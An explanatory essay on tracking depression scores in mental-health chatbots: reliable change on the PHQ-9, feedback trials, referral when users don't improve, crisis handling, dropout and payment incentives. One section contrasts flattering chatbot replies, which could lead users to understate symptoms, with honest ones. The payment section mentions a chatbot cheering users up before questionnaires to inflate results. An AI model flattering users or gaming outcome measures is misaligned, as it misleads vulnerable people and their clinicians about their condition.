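An app can measure progress by giving people the same questionnaire every two weeks and comparing each score with their first one. On the PHQ-9, a fall of less than 6 points could easily be measurement error, so a better score after one fortnight is rarely enough to show real improvement. Tracking scores can also improve treatment slightly, mostly when a clinician acts on the results. Researchers know much less about what happens when the results go only to software.

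### How big does a change have to be?

People's answers vary from one day to the next even if their depression hasn't changed. Researchers estimate this variation from the questionnaire's reliability, r, which is the correlation between scores when the same people fill it in twice. If SD is the standard deviation of the scores, the typical error in one score is SD × √(1 − r). A comparison between two scores contains two errors, which makes its typical error √2 times as large. About 95% of chance differences are smaller than 1.96 times that amount, so the threshold for reliable change is

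smallest reliable difference = 1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − r))

With an SD of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, the typical error is 2 points for one score and 2.8 points for the difference between two scores. The threshold is therefore 5.5 points, and because PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, a change must be at least 6 points to exceed it. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) reports that England's public therapy services also use 6 points.

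Other studies use 5 points, because the threshold depends on whom researchers test. Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, used the same reliability but an SD of 4, which gives 4.4. Everyone in their trial had scored at least 10, which probably narrowed the spread of scores. Reliability estimates also vary. *Charting the course of depression care* pooled eight studies and got 0.82, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 0.90. With an SD of 5, the threshold would be between 5 and 8 whole points across that range.

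A fall in someone's depression score can matter to them before it is large enough to be reliable. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues used two trials with 1,122 patients to compare changes in PHQ-9 scores with whether people said they felt better. Patients who started at 16, like Ruth, had an even chance of saying they felt better after a fall of 5 points and a 75% chance after a fall of 9. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) followed 400 patients in British general practice and put the smallest noticeable improvement at about a fifth of the starting score, or roughly 3 points for Ruth. She could feel better weeks before her score shows a reliable change, so an app should ask whether she feels better as well as giving her the PHQ-9.

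### Twelve weeks of Ruth's scores

Suppose Ruth fills in the PHQ-9 when she starts using an app and every two weeks after that.

| Week | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 16 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Fall since the start | | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Reliable change (a fall of 6 or more) | | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Response (a score of 8 or less) | | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
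| Remission (a score under 5) | | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Her improvement first counts as reliable in week 8, when her score is 7 points lower than at the start. By week 10 it is only 5 points lower, so an app that had reported success in week 8 would have to retract it. In week 12 her score is half what it was at the start, which counts as a response.

Ruth's rise from 9 to 11 is well within measurement error. It isn't a relapse, because she hasn't yet been in remission, and even if a score below 10 counted as remission, a relapse would take a rise of at least 5 points. At 8 she still has mild symptoms, and her score would have to fall another 4 points to reach remission.

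Checking more often makes a false sign of improvement more likely. If Ruth's depression never changed, any one follow-up score would have about a 2.5% chance of being at least 5.5 points below her first. Over six follow-ups, the chance of at least one score that low is about 10%, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and don't carry over from one form to the next. An app could wait for two scores that low in a row before telling her that she has clearly improved.

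The app could also compare averages of several scores, because errors partly cancel out. Ruth's first three scores average 14.7 and her last three 9.3, a fall of 5.3 points. On the same assumptions, the threshold for a difference between two averages of three scores is only 3.2 points. Averaging makes a modest improvement easier to detect, but the app has to wait longer to collect the scores.

### Why frequent updates mislead

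An app that compared each of Ruth's scores with the previous one would tell her four times that she was improving and twice that she was getting worse. None of these six changes (falls of 1, 2, 5 and 3 points and rises of 1 and 2) is reliable. Only the comparison with her first score shows the improvement.

A weekly "you are improving" message would be even worse. The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, so this week's score and last week's would cover some of the same days. Many people who feel no different would also receive the message. In one of the trials that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues used, patients who felt "about the same" after two weeks had scores that fell by 0.95 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.62. If those changes follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of these patients had scores that fell by at least 3 points.

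Daily mood ratings vary even more. Suppose Ruth rates her mood out of ten every evening, starting on Monday, and records 3, 5, 2, 6, 4, 3 and then 7 on Sunday, which she spent with her sister. An app that compared Sunday with Monday would report that her mood had more than doubled. The rating also covers only one of the nine symptoms, so it wouldn't reflect a week of bad sleep. Her average will be too low if she opens the app only on bad nights, and too high if she rates her mood only after a relaxing exercise.

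Simple mood ratings work much better for groups than for individuals, because one person's bad day hardly affects an average of hundreds. In the Mindsurf trial in Mexico, Angelucci and colleagues found that women's weekly mood emojis correlated strongly with their answers to longer surveys. For an individual like Ruth, daily ratings are more useful for noticing that she feels better after seeing her sister than for judging whether she is recovering.

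### Does keeping score help people recover?

Sharing regular questionnaire scores with clinicians or patients improves treatment a little on average. de Jong, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, reviewed eleven meta-analyses of this practice, called progress feedback, in which patients fill in questionnaires throughout treatment and the clinician, the patient or both see the results. The largest meta-analysis covered 58 studies and 21,699 patients and found an effect size of 0.15, which is less than one point on the PHQ-9. It also estimated that feedback would lower a 20% dropout rate to about 17%.

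Feedback could help because therapists are poor at spotting patients who are getting worse. De Jong and colleagues describe a study in which therapists expected 3 of 550 patients to deteriorate, and 40 did.

More advanced systems use expected-recovery curves to identify these patients. The software uses the scores of earlier patients who started at a similar level to work out the range in which most of them scored at each point in treatment. It alerts the therapist if a new patient scores above that range. Suppose that earlier patients who started at about 16 averaged 12 in week 6, and nine in ten of them scored 16 or less. Ruth's 14 is worse than average but wouldn't trigger an alert, whereas a 17 would.

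In the largest meta-analysis, the effect for patients who were off track was 0.17, barely higher than for all patients. When therapists of off-track patients also got tools to find out what was going wrong, such as questionnaires on motivation or the working alliance, the effect was between 0.35 and 0.49, or about 2 PHQ-9 points. One trial found that alerts alone helped off-track patients, but its therapists had also learned how to deal with obstacles to progress. Other studies found no benefit, and de Jong and colleagues warn that an alert without advice on what to do can be demoralising.

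Even these modest results rest on fairly weak studies. Many used the same questionnaire to give feedback and to judge the outcome, so patients may have learned to watch that score or tried to please their therapist. For patients with very severe disorders, some studies found no benefit or even possible harm. But the average effect may understate what feedback can do, because many therapists ignored it. In one trial, a third of therapists never opened a report.

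Two randomised trials show how much depends on what happens after someone fills in the form.

*Depression follow-up monitoring with the PHQ-9* (Kendrick, Dowrick and colleagues, 2024) reports on 529 patients with new episodes of depression from 141 general practices in England and Wales. In half of the practices, patients filled in the PHQ-9 questionnaire soon after diagnosis and received written feedback on their scores and possible treatments. Their doctors were supposed to repeat the questionnaire 10 to 35 days later but recorded a second score for only 40.9% of them. After 12 weeks, patients in these practices were no less depressed than those in the other practices. They reported a better quality of life after 26 weeks, and the researchers couldn't rule out a worthwhile effect on depression at that point.

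*Measurement-Based Care to Enhance Antidepressant Treatment Outcomes in Major Depressive Disorder* (Husain, Nigah and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that assigned 154 adults to standard care or measurement-based care, both with antidepressants. In measurement-based care, patients reported symptoms and side effects at every visit, and doctors had to follow a protocol for when to raise the dose or switch drugs in response. A coordinator checked each decision and contacted doctors who departed from the protocol. The median time to remission was 4 weeks with measurement-based care and 8 with standard care. In week 12, 72% of those still in the trial were in remission with measurement-based care, compared with 51% with standard care. By week 24 the figures were 73% and 63%, a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

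The measured patients also received higher doses and saw their doctors more often between weeks 5 and 12. The questionnaire probably helped mainly because it led doctors to change treatments that weren't working. A similar trial in China, summarised in *The relevance of phenotypic definition in treatment resistant forms*, recorded 44 medication adjustments with measurement-based care and 23 without it.

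### What if only software sees the score?

A chatbot can't raise a dose or phone a colleague, so these results may not apply to it. It could change its own approach when Ruth's scores are poor, but clinicians made the changes in these trials. We also can't tell from them whether she would benefit from seeing her own graph without a therapist to discuss it with.

The closest evidence is the DISCOVER trial in Germany, which Sikorski and colleagues analysed. It screened people online with the PHQ-9 and selected those who scored at least 10 and had no recent diagnosis or treatment. It then randomly assigned them to get no feedback, a standard message about their result and where to find help, or a message tailored to their symptoms. Automated feedback did not reduce depression or lead enough people to get care.

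After a month, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent in 12.3% of people who got the standard message, 8.1% of those who got the tailored one and 6.4% of those who got none. The difference between the standard message and no message was statistically significant, but the researchers tested several possible harms, so it could be due to chance. After six months, the groups no longer clearly differed. Feedback didn't make people's depression worse overall.

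People in DISCOVER received their result once, whereas Ruth would get one every fortnight. A company could test the effect of repeated results by collecting scores from all its users but showing only a random half their scores. It should check both whether depression falls and whether suicidal thoughts increase.

The app would also have to track the ninth question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, separately. If Ruth's total falls from 13 to 11 while her answer to that question rises from 0 to 2, an app that tracks only the total will record progress. An answer of 0 doesn't prove that she is safe. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018) warns that standard risk questions used alone are very poor predictors.

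Expected-recovery curves need care in an app because so many users leave. If people who weren't improving had left before week 6, the curve would describe only those who did well, and Ruth would look off track when she was doing about as well as most people. If people had left because they felt better, the curve would show too little improvement, and the app could miss someone who needs help. A company also shouldn't smooth away the ups and downs in users' scores. Forand and colleagues found that, among patients who hadn't responded after 24 sessions of therapy, those whose scores had varied more from week to week were more likely to respond later.

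### What to ask about besides symptoms

Ruth could score 8 and still be unable to work, or score 12 and be back at her job. The manual's therapists therefore use the Work and Social Adjustment Scale at every session to ask patients how far their problems interfere with work, home life and relationships. They also measure anxiety each time and agree on goals at the first assessment. de Jong and colleagues cite research in which patients preferred measures of quality of life and wellbeing to symptom measures.

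Questions about specific events are harder to answer out of habit than questions about feelings. Angelucci and colleagues asked women when they went to bed and got up, how many workdays they had missed in the past week, and how often they had raised their voice in anger. Women with access to Mindsurf missed 16% fewer workdays than the waitlist group. They also scored better on a loneliness scale, which matters for a product that could replace time with other people.

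Progress on personal goals shows whether someone is getting what she came for, but it can make a product look better than it is. In the year-long study of Ash, Hull and colleagues asked people to name three goals. After six weeks, about 95% of those who answered reported progress or complete success, even though the researchers' model classified 57% of all participants as non-responders. People may have chosen easy goals or made progress while still depressed, and those who had made no progress may not have answered. Ruth's progress on her goal of ringing her sister every Saturday is worth recording, but it can't replace her PHQ-9 score.

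An app could also ask Ruth whether she is using what she learned. De Jong and colleagues describe a ten-day course of group CBT in which patients who used the skills more, and with more confidence, had fewer symptoms. If Ruth isn't improving, that means something different if she hasn't planned a single activity than if she has planned one every day.

### When better scores don't mean better health

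Filling in a questionnaire repeatedly can lower the score by itself. In one of Bauer-Staeb and colleagues' two trials, patients who said they felt about the same still scored 0.95 points lower on the second form than on the first. The fall shrank to 0.42 points by the third form and 0.22 by the fourth. These patients may have become used to the questions, or the early fall may be regression to the mean. A fall of 1 point is trivial for one person but about as large as the smallest average benefit in the meta-analyses of chatbots. A company therefore needs a comparison group that fills in the same forms as often.

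Some people will also improve reliably without the product. In *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Digital Interventions for Depressive Symptoms*, a trial with working adults, 39 people in the control group started with probable depression. By the last follow-up, 8 of them (21%) had improved by at least 5 points on the PHQ-8. When Ruth's improvement becomes reliable, the app can tell her that she is better, but not that it caused the improvement.

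A chatbot that flatters a user could distort the measurement. If it has praised her progress all week and then cheerfully asks whether she still feels hopeless, she may understate her symptoms to avoid disappointing it. It might also record "most days, I suppose" as the milder "several days". The app should show her the questionnaire in its original wording, on a plain form outside the conversation, and calculate the score by a fixed rule.

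Fixed rules can also keep the comments on her score honest.

| | Flattering reply | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Week 4, score 13 | Wow, you're really turning a corner! | You're 3 points lower than when you started. That could be a real change or ordinary variation. Do you feel any different? |
| Week 8, score 9 | You've beaten it! | You're 7 points lower than when you started, which is more than chance usually produces. Your next score will help show whether it lasts. |
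| Week 10, score 11 | Don't worry about the number, you're doing amazingly! | You're up 2 points, which is within ordinary variation, and still 5 points lower than when you started. |

The flattering replies would leave Ruth unprepared for week 10 and give her no reason to trust the app's good news in week 12.

### Keeping track of people who leave

A company can't assume that someone who stops answering has stayed the same. If Ruth had left after week 6, her last score would have been 14, and a company that kept using it would never have learned that she reached 8. If she had left after week 8, her 9 would have counted as a lasting improvement, although she was back at 11 two weeks later.

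The simplest safeguard is to report the lowest and highest response rates that the missing data allow. Suppose 200 people start using an app and 120 fill in the PHQ-9 after three months, of whom 60 have improved enough to count as responders. The response rate among those 120 is 50%, which is the figure the company will want to advertise. The rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the missing 80 improved that much, to 70%, if they all did. Sikorski and colleagues checked for harms in the same way, assuming first that everyone who had dropped out got worse and then that nobody had.

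Comparisons between groups have a further problem if one group answers less often. In the Mindsurf trial, women with access to the app were 9 percentage points less likely than the waitlist group to send the weekly mood emoji. Angelucci and colleagues used Lee bounds, a method that removes answers from the group that replied more often until the response rates match. Removing the happiest answers gives one limit for the app's effect, and removing the saddest gives the other.

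The definition of a success rate can also hide the people missing from it. NHS England's *Service standards* call for reliable improvement in at least 69% of patients who complete a course of treatment, which can be as short as two sessions. An app company that used a similar rule could leave out everyone who tried the chatbot once and gave up.

It is better to reach the people who have dropped out. The app can ask Ruth at the start for permission to text or email her for a year, even if she deletes it. Each message should link to the form without requiring a login. DISCOVER sent up to ten reminder emails and also phoned people for interviews, trying at different times of day. A company could phone a random sample of those who don't reply to learn whether they are doing worse than those who do. It should also ask why they left, which usage data can't show. The messages shouldn't try to win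 Ruth back, or people who disliked the app will be the least likely to answer.

### A schedule for the first year

The evidence supports checking repeatedly in the early weeks and again long afterwards, but it doesn't establish the best interval. De Jong and colleagues note that only some studies have compared features of feedback systems. Forand's patients filled in the PHQ-9 before every session, while Ash's users filled it in after 2, 4, 6 and 10 weeks and after 6 and 12 months. A schedule close to Ash's would be reasonable for Ruth.

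| When | What to ask |
|---|---|
| At the start | PHQ-9, how long she has been depressed, work and daily life, sleep, time with other people, and up to three goals |
| Every two weeks until week 12 | PHQ-9, and whether she feels better, the same or worse |
| Weeks 6 and 12 | Work and daily life, sleep, time with other people, and goals |
| Months 6 and 12, whether or not she still uses the app | Everything again, and what other treatment she has had |

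Giving the PHQ-9 every two weeks matches the period it covers and provides six follow-up scores in the first three months. The other questions come less often because a long form every two weeks would discourage people from answering. The later checks matter because many people lose their initial improvement, as many of Forand's patients did.

Ruth could still relapse in month 4 and recover by month 6 without the app detecting it. The app could let her fill in the PHQ-9 whenever she feels worse, but it should keep those scores separate from the scheduled ones. Otherwise her average would seem to worsen only because she filled in extra forms on bad days.

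## What should happen when a user is not improving?

If someone's depression hasn't improved after about six weeks, a chatbot should tell them that their current approach doesn't seem to be working and help them find a clinician. If they get worse or think about suicide, it should act immediately. Telling people that recovery is slow can interfere with both responses. "Give it time" is sensible advice in week 2, but it still sounds sensible in week 20, so it can keep someone in a failing treatment for months.

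Human therapists make this mistake too. Forand and colleagues note that therapists commonly carry on with a patient who isn't responding until the patient improves or leaves. A therapist has some reason to stop, because another patient could use the appointment. A chatbot can talk to any number of people at once, so its maker has no such reason to ask whether Ruth should still be using it.

Lack of improvement is also common. According to NHS figures for July 2025, 67.6% of people who finished a course of talking therapy in England had reliably improved, so about a third had not.

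### When guidelines say to change treatment

Many health services organise depression treatment as stepped care. Patients usually start with the least intensive treatment that is effective for their level of illness, and move up or down according to rules set in advance. The alternative is stratified care, which matches people to a level of treatment at the start, based on how severe and complex their problems are. *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* (Lam, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) describes both approaches as effective.

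A chatbot could be a low step in such a system, but only if there is a next step and a rule for moving to it. A chatbot may also be the wrong place for Ruth to start. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, classes a PHQ-9 score of 16 or more as "more severe" depression. Lam and colleagues say that people with mild depression and low safety risk may consider a digital programme on its own if it comes with human guidance. For moderate depression, they recommend digital programmes only alongside therapy or medication.

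Both guidelines set early review points.

| Time in treatment | What the guidelines advise |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 weeks | Review how well the treatment is working (NICE) |
| 4 weeks on an antidepressant | If the score has fallen by less than 20%, consider a higher dose or a different drug (Lam and colleagues) |
| 4 to 6 weeks of therapy, with or without medication | If there has been no response at all, look for the reason and try to fix it (NICE) |
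| After those changes have had time to work | If there is still no response, review the diagnosis and discuss other treatments (NICE) |

Someone whose score has fallen from 17 to 12 is improving and may have good reason to continue, so "no response at all" doesn't describe everyone whose score has fallen by less than half.

NICE reviewed its guideline in January 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. It wrote these review points for treatments given by clinicians, so applying them to chatbots is a matter of judgement. But the evidence for chatbots is weaker than for therapy, so it would be strange to give them longer to show results.

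### The odds of a late response

Forand and colleagues' study of 7,161 therapy patients can show what waiting offers. Of all patients, 67.9% responded at some point, and 81.9% of those did so by session 12. The chance that a patient who hadn't responded by then would do so later is therefore

0.679 × (1 − 0.819) / (1 − 0.679 × 0.819) = 0.123 / 0.444 = 28%

The same calculation works for session 24, by which point 96% of the eventual responders had responded.

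| Out of every 100 patients | Session 12 | Session 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Have responded | 55.6 | 65.2 |
| Have not responded yet | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| Will respond later | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Chance of a later response for those who haven't responded | 28% | 8% |

These percentages are too low for someone who stays in therapy, because they also count people who had already left and couldn't record a later response. About 2,490 patients hadn't responded by session 24, but only 778 of them were still in care. Roughly 194 patients responded after that session, which is 25% of the 778. The paper gives 778 as 7.7% of its patients, but it is 10.9%. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the chance of responding would be about 35%. The chance of remission after session 24 was about 16% among those still in care.

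A patient who has not responded after 24 sessions has perhaps a one in four chance of responding if she continues. Those odds are poor enough that she should know about her other options. The people who stayed in therapy may have been the ones who felt they were making progress, in which case the odds would be worse for a typical non-responder. Some late responders might also have improved without more therapy.

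After session 24, only the earlier course of symptoms helped predict who would respond. Patients were more likely to respond if they had already improved somewhat or if their scores had varied a lot. This is partly arithmetic, because someone whose score has fallen by 40% needs only a little more to reach 50%, and someone whose scores vary widely is more likely to reach it once by chance. Still, the researchers reasonably suggest that people whose scores have stayed high and flat should switch to a different or more intensive treatment, while those whose scores have moved somewhat may benefit from continuing.

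### Six flat weeks

Suppose Ruth's scores in weeks 0, 2, 4 and 6 are 17, 16, 17 and 15. Her score has fallen by 2 points, or about 12%, which is well short of reliable change. She would have to score 13 or less to show a 20% improvement. The average of her first two scores is 16.5 and the average of her last two is 16, a difference of only half a point. A chatbot built to encourage her could still call the 15 progress because it is her lowest score.

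There is a fair argument for waiting, but the evidence comes from patients who were seeing human therapists or counsellors. Ruth has only a chatbot, and her scores have barely moved. In Forand's study, half of the eventual responders had responded by session 6, so a patient who hadn't responded by then still had about an even chance of doing so. Singla and colleagues found that people who didn't respond early to behavioural activation still improved by almost 7 points on average.

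She can book an appointment while she waits to see whether she improves. If she books in week 6, she may not start treatment until week 12, and she can cancel if she is much better by then. If the chatbot waits until week 12 to suggest booking, she could still be waiting for treatment in week 18.

The chatbot could tell her:

> Your scores over the past six weeks were 17, 16, 17 and 15, so you're feeling about as bad as when you started. What we've been doing doesn't seem to be helping enough. That happens to many people, and it isn't your fault. Other treatments may work better, so I think you should see a doctor or therapist now. I can put your scores and what you've tried on one page for you to take. Shall we find out how to book? I'll check on Thursday how you got on.

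This follows the order in NICE's *Depression in adults* (2022), a flowchart that tells clinicians to offer reassurance and hope when they discuss further treatment. The reply should promise no more than that, because Lam and colleagues report that only about half of patients respond to a first antidepressant within eight weeks, and that of those who don't reach remission on one drug, only a quarter do on a second.

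While Ruth waits, the chatbot should find out why its approach isn't working. If her plans were too ambitious, it could suggest one ten-minute walk instead of three outings a week. Sometimes the tool itself is the problem. In *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a participant using an insomnia programme said that tracking bad nights made her more anxious about sleep, although the programme eventually helped her. If the questionnaires or the mood diary upset Ruth, the app could ask for them less often.

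A clinician can look for causes that a chatbot can't check. Lam and colleagues recommend inexpensive blood tests for anaemia and thyroid problems, both of which can cause low mood and tiredness. They also list sleep apnoea, alcohol problems and undiagnosed bipolar disorder among the reasons treatment fails. If Ruth has bipolar disorder, she won't find out by planning activities for another six weeks.

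At a score of 15 to 17, the chatbot could reasonably suggest that she ask about therapy and medication. According to Lam and colleagues, the two work about equally well at first for moderate depression, but people who had CBT are doing better 6 to 12 months later. Combining them works better than either alone, and Lam and colleagues recommend the combination for severe depression. The chatbot shouldn't recommend a particular drug, or tell her to change or stop one she already takes.

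More intensive treatment, such as specialist care, makes sense if Ruth has already given a proper treatment a fair trial, or if she can no longer work or look after herself. Evidence from medication also suggests adding to a treatment before replacing it. Lam and colleagues report that people who switch antidepressants do no better on average than people who stay on the same one, but that adding CBT to usual care does improve results for people who responded poorly to an antidepressant. So Ruth can keep using the chatbot when she sees a therapist, as long as it no longer presents itself as her main treatment.

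### What can't wait for a review

A review in six weeks is for someone who is staying about the same. If Ruth's score rises from 17 to 23, the increase is large enough to be reliable, and the chatbot should recommend that she contact a clinician that day. It shouldn't wait for a second score, as it can when a user improves, because the delay could be dangerous. Even a rise of 3 or 4 points is a reason to ask what has happened.

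A chatbot should respond to suicidal thoughts whatever a user's total score is. NICE says clinicians should always ask people with depression directly about suicidal thoughts and any intent to act on them, and urgently refer anyone at considerable immediate risk to specialist services. A chatbot should ask just as directly and show the user how to reach a crisis line or emergency services. In the United States and Canada, people can call or text 988. The chatbot should also encourage the user to contact someone they trust, and alert trained staff if the company has them. It should not bring up how long recovery usually takes during this conversation.

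Lam and colleagues recommend that people at risk of suicide write a safety plan with a clinician. The plan lists their warning signs, ways to cope, people and places that provide distraction, friends or family who can help, professional contacts, and ways to make their surroundings safer. An app could keep the plan where Ruth can open it quickly. If she mentions suicide, the app shouldn't lock her out, since that could leave her with less support than before. NICE likewise tells clinicians not to withhold depression treatment because of suicide risk.

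Some people get into danger gradually, without ever sending an alarming message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of chatbot users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Others sleep badly, withdraw from people or use the chatbot compulsively. A filter that checks each message separately could miss these changes, so the company also has to look at how a person's conversations change over time.

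### How many people get worse?

In trials, about one person in twenty gets clearly worse during treatment for depression, a smaller share than among people who don't get the treatment.

| | Got worse with treatment | Got worse in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy, 228 trials | 5% | 12% to 13% |
| Self-guided online CBT, 13 trials | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Ash, first six weeks | 2.3% of those who answered | No comparison group |

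The first row comes from *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change*, a meta-analysis that also found that 41% of therapy patients had responded after about two months, compared with 16% on waitlists. The second comes from *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018), which analysed data from 3,805 people. Its result is reassuring about symptoms during the trials, which lasted a few months at most. But critics had also worried that self-help would delay effective care, and the result can't show whether people who didn't improve then took longer to find a therapist.

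All these percentages depend on how researchers measure worsening. In *Comparative effectiveness of short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy and cognitive behavioral therapy*, 6% of patients had reliably worsened on one depression scale and 10% on another. *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy* argues that the usual method misses many people who get worse. If only rises of at least 6 points count, someone who is truly 4 points worse isn't counted. After estimating how much of the variation in scores was measurement error, the paper concludes that 19% of young people got worse during therapy, not 6%. By the same method, 36% of those in comparison groups got worse.

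The low figure for Ash comes from Hull and colleagues, who found that 5 of 217 people had deteriorated on the PHQ-9 by week 6. Another 82 people in the study didn't answer, so the true share could be anywhere from 1.7% to 29%. The top of that range is very unlikely, but the missing people may well have done worse than those who answered. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) cites research in which people who weren't improving stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than those who were. The paper proposes estimating scores from people's conversations instead. That could help with users who ignore questionnaires but keep talking, though not with those who have stopped using the app.

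### Do chatbots notice, and do people get help?

Chatbots can detect many crisis messages, but there is much less evidence that they can detect when a treatment isn't working. In Hull and colleagues' study, Ash's safety filters flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians judged that the chatbot had directed people to appropriate help in all 76. The clinicians also checked a random 1,200 sessions for missed crises and found none. That result is still compatible with about 18 missed crises across the whole study. People with active suicidal thoughts couldn't join, so detecting crises was also easier than it would be among the general public.

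These filters are designed to detect crises, and most people who aren't improving never have one. More than half of Ash's users were in the non-responding group. The model had no access to their questionnaire scores, so it couldn't have used them to detect six weeks without improvement. It did more often encourage people with worse depression to draw on friends and family, apparently because of what they said. That is useful, but a fixed rule that triggers a referral based on the scores would be simpler and more dependable.

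A correct referral also doesn't ensure that a user gets care. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports on Wysa, a chatbot offered to people who had been referred for mental health care. Four users pressed its button for urgent help, and the software flagged suicidal language from one user. The paper reports that they were pointed to appropriate help. We can't learn much from so few cases about how reliably this works, and users who are told where to find care may still not receive it.

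The evidence on whether apps can move users into care is mixed. The automated messages in the DISCOVER trial didn't get enough people into care. Access to Mindsurf made women more likely to see a therapist, but hardly any of them used the app's own referral service.

A company could check whether its referrals work by counting how many users it advises to see a clinician, how many book an appointment and how many attend. It could then randomly assign some of these users to get a list of services and others to get help with booking and a follow-up message a week later. NICE tells practitioners to try repeatedly to contact people with milder depression who have put off treatment and miss a follow-up appointment, and a chatbot can easily send a second message. If Ruth faces a long wait, the chatbot can keep in touch, check whether she is getting worse and help her practise what she has learned.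 The company shouldn't count her referral as successful until a clinician has seen her.

### Finishing well

People who improve also need a planned way to stop using the app. Suppose Ruth has scored under 5 twice, two weeks apart, which is the stopping point she set with the app. Before she leaves, the app should check her individual answers. A score of 4 could mean mild trouble with several things, or bad sleep nearly every day and one other slight symptom. Lam and colleagues recommend treating symptoms that remain after remission, because such symptoms are among the best-established risk factors for another episode. If Ruth still sleeps badly, a few weeks of work on her sleep may help her more than general conversation.

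The last conversations can then produce a short plan for staying well. NICE suggests that people review what helped, decide how to keep doing it, and identify the situations and warning signs that came before they got worse. It also advises planning for difficult events in the coming year, including anniversaries. Ruth's plan might fit on one page:

- Keep the Saturday phone call with her sister and two walks a week.
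- Watch for waking at four in the morning and cancelling plans, which came first last time.
- If either lasts two weeks, fill in the PHQ-9 and tell her sister.
- If she scores 10 or more, book an appointment with her doctor.
- Arrange to be with someone in March, on the anniversary of her father's death.

If she takes an antidepressant, the app should add that feeling well isn't a reason to stop it suddenly. Lam and colleagues recommend continuing it for 6 to 12 months after remission, and longer for people at higher risk of relapse. Her doctor can help her come off it gradually.

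For people at higher risk who need more than a plan, NICE describes relapse prevention courses, usually with 8 sessions over two or three months and optional extra sessions over the following year. Lam and colleagues give four booster sessions over 12 months as an example. A chatbot could copy that schedule with a few planned check-ins, each with a purpose, such as reviewing warning signs or preparing for a stressful month. Four check-ins a year would be a far smaller commitment than talking every night, but it is unknown whether check-ins with software prevent relapse.

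If Ruth becomes depressed again, she should be able to come back without repeating the first lesson or explaining everything again. If she agreed to it, the app should have kept her plan and scores, and it should ask what has changed. It can reasonably start with what worked before, which NICE allows for when choosing a treatment, but it should also set a new review date. If she returns with a score of 21, the app should direct her to a clinician at once, however well the chatbot worked last time.

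## What do payment and regulation reward?

A company that charges Ruth by the month earns more the longer she stays, whether or not she is still depressed. A planned ending or an early referral to a therapist therefore costs the company money. Other payment models create different incentives. Regulators have begun to ask about overuse and evidence of benefit, but they have not said how many months a benefit should last.

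### Benefits that outlast the income

In the Mindsurf trial, most of the women stopped using the app within two months, but the benefit lasted. If women pay only while they use an app, its maker collects most of its income in the first weeks and nothing for the months of better health that follow. Angelucci and colleagues therefore conclude that companies may supply less of this care than would be best for society, and that it may need another source of funding.

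Mindsurf sells mostly to institutions, at about $1 per user per month, or $6 for six months. Women with access missed about two fewer days of work over those six months. The researchers value that time at $35, based on Mexico's minimum wage, which is almost six times the cost. Their second estimate puts the benefits at about 400 times the cost, but it depends on valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000, so I put much less weight on it.

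Many people forget to cancel when they stop using an app, and others buy a year in advance. This weakens the argument, which depends on people cancelling when they stop. A company can earn more from a short-lived habit than you would expect from its usage figures, but only by charging people for months in which they get nothing new.

### Three ways to charge

Suppose three companies each have 100 users like Ruth. The first sells a short course, the second a short course with better lessons, and the third a companion that people talk to every night.

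| | Short course | Better short course | Nightly companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in use | 2 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| Users clearly better after six months | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Income at $10 a month | $2,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Income at $30 per course | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Income at $75 per user clearly better | $3,000 | $3,750 | $3,000 |

Under the subscription, a company earns two and a half times as much from the nightly companion as from the short course for the same result, and earns nothing extra for better lessons. It can raise its income by making subscriptions hard to cancel, or by telling people who have recovered that they still need the app.

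A fixed fee gives the company no reason to keep Ruth talking, but also no reason to care what happens after she pays. So it could spend less on lessons and follow-up, sell the course to people who don't need it, or tell everyone who finishes that they need the advanced course.

Only the third method pays more for the better course, but it depends on measuring improvement honestly. If 25 of the 40 people would have improved anyway, $1,875 of the $3,000 pays for recoveries the company didn't cause. The company could increase that share by recruiting people in their worst week and turning away those with long-standing depression. It could also have the chatbot cheer people up just before the questionnaire.

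### What insurers pay for

Germany's system is closest to a course fee. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe apps listed by the federal medicines agency, usually for 90 days at a time, and public health insurers pay. An app can get a provisional listing for a year while its maker gathers evidence of benefit. Under a 2024 law, at least a fifth of the price is to depend on performance from 2026, measured partly by how long and how often patients use the app. Mindsurf's results suggest that use is a poor measure of performance, and paying for it would repeat the main fault of a subscription.

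In 2025, Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, introduced billing codes that pay clinicians for supplying a digital mental health device for a course of treatment and for the time they spend each month managing its use. The codes cover only devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm's note from mid-2026, reports that the FDA has authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health, so Ruth's chatbot wouldn't qualify.

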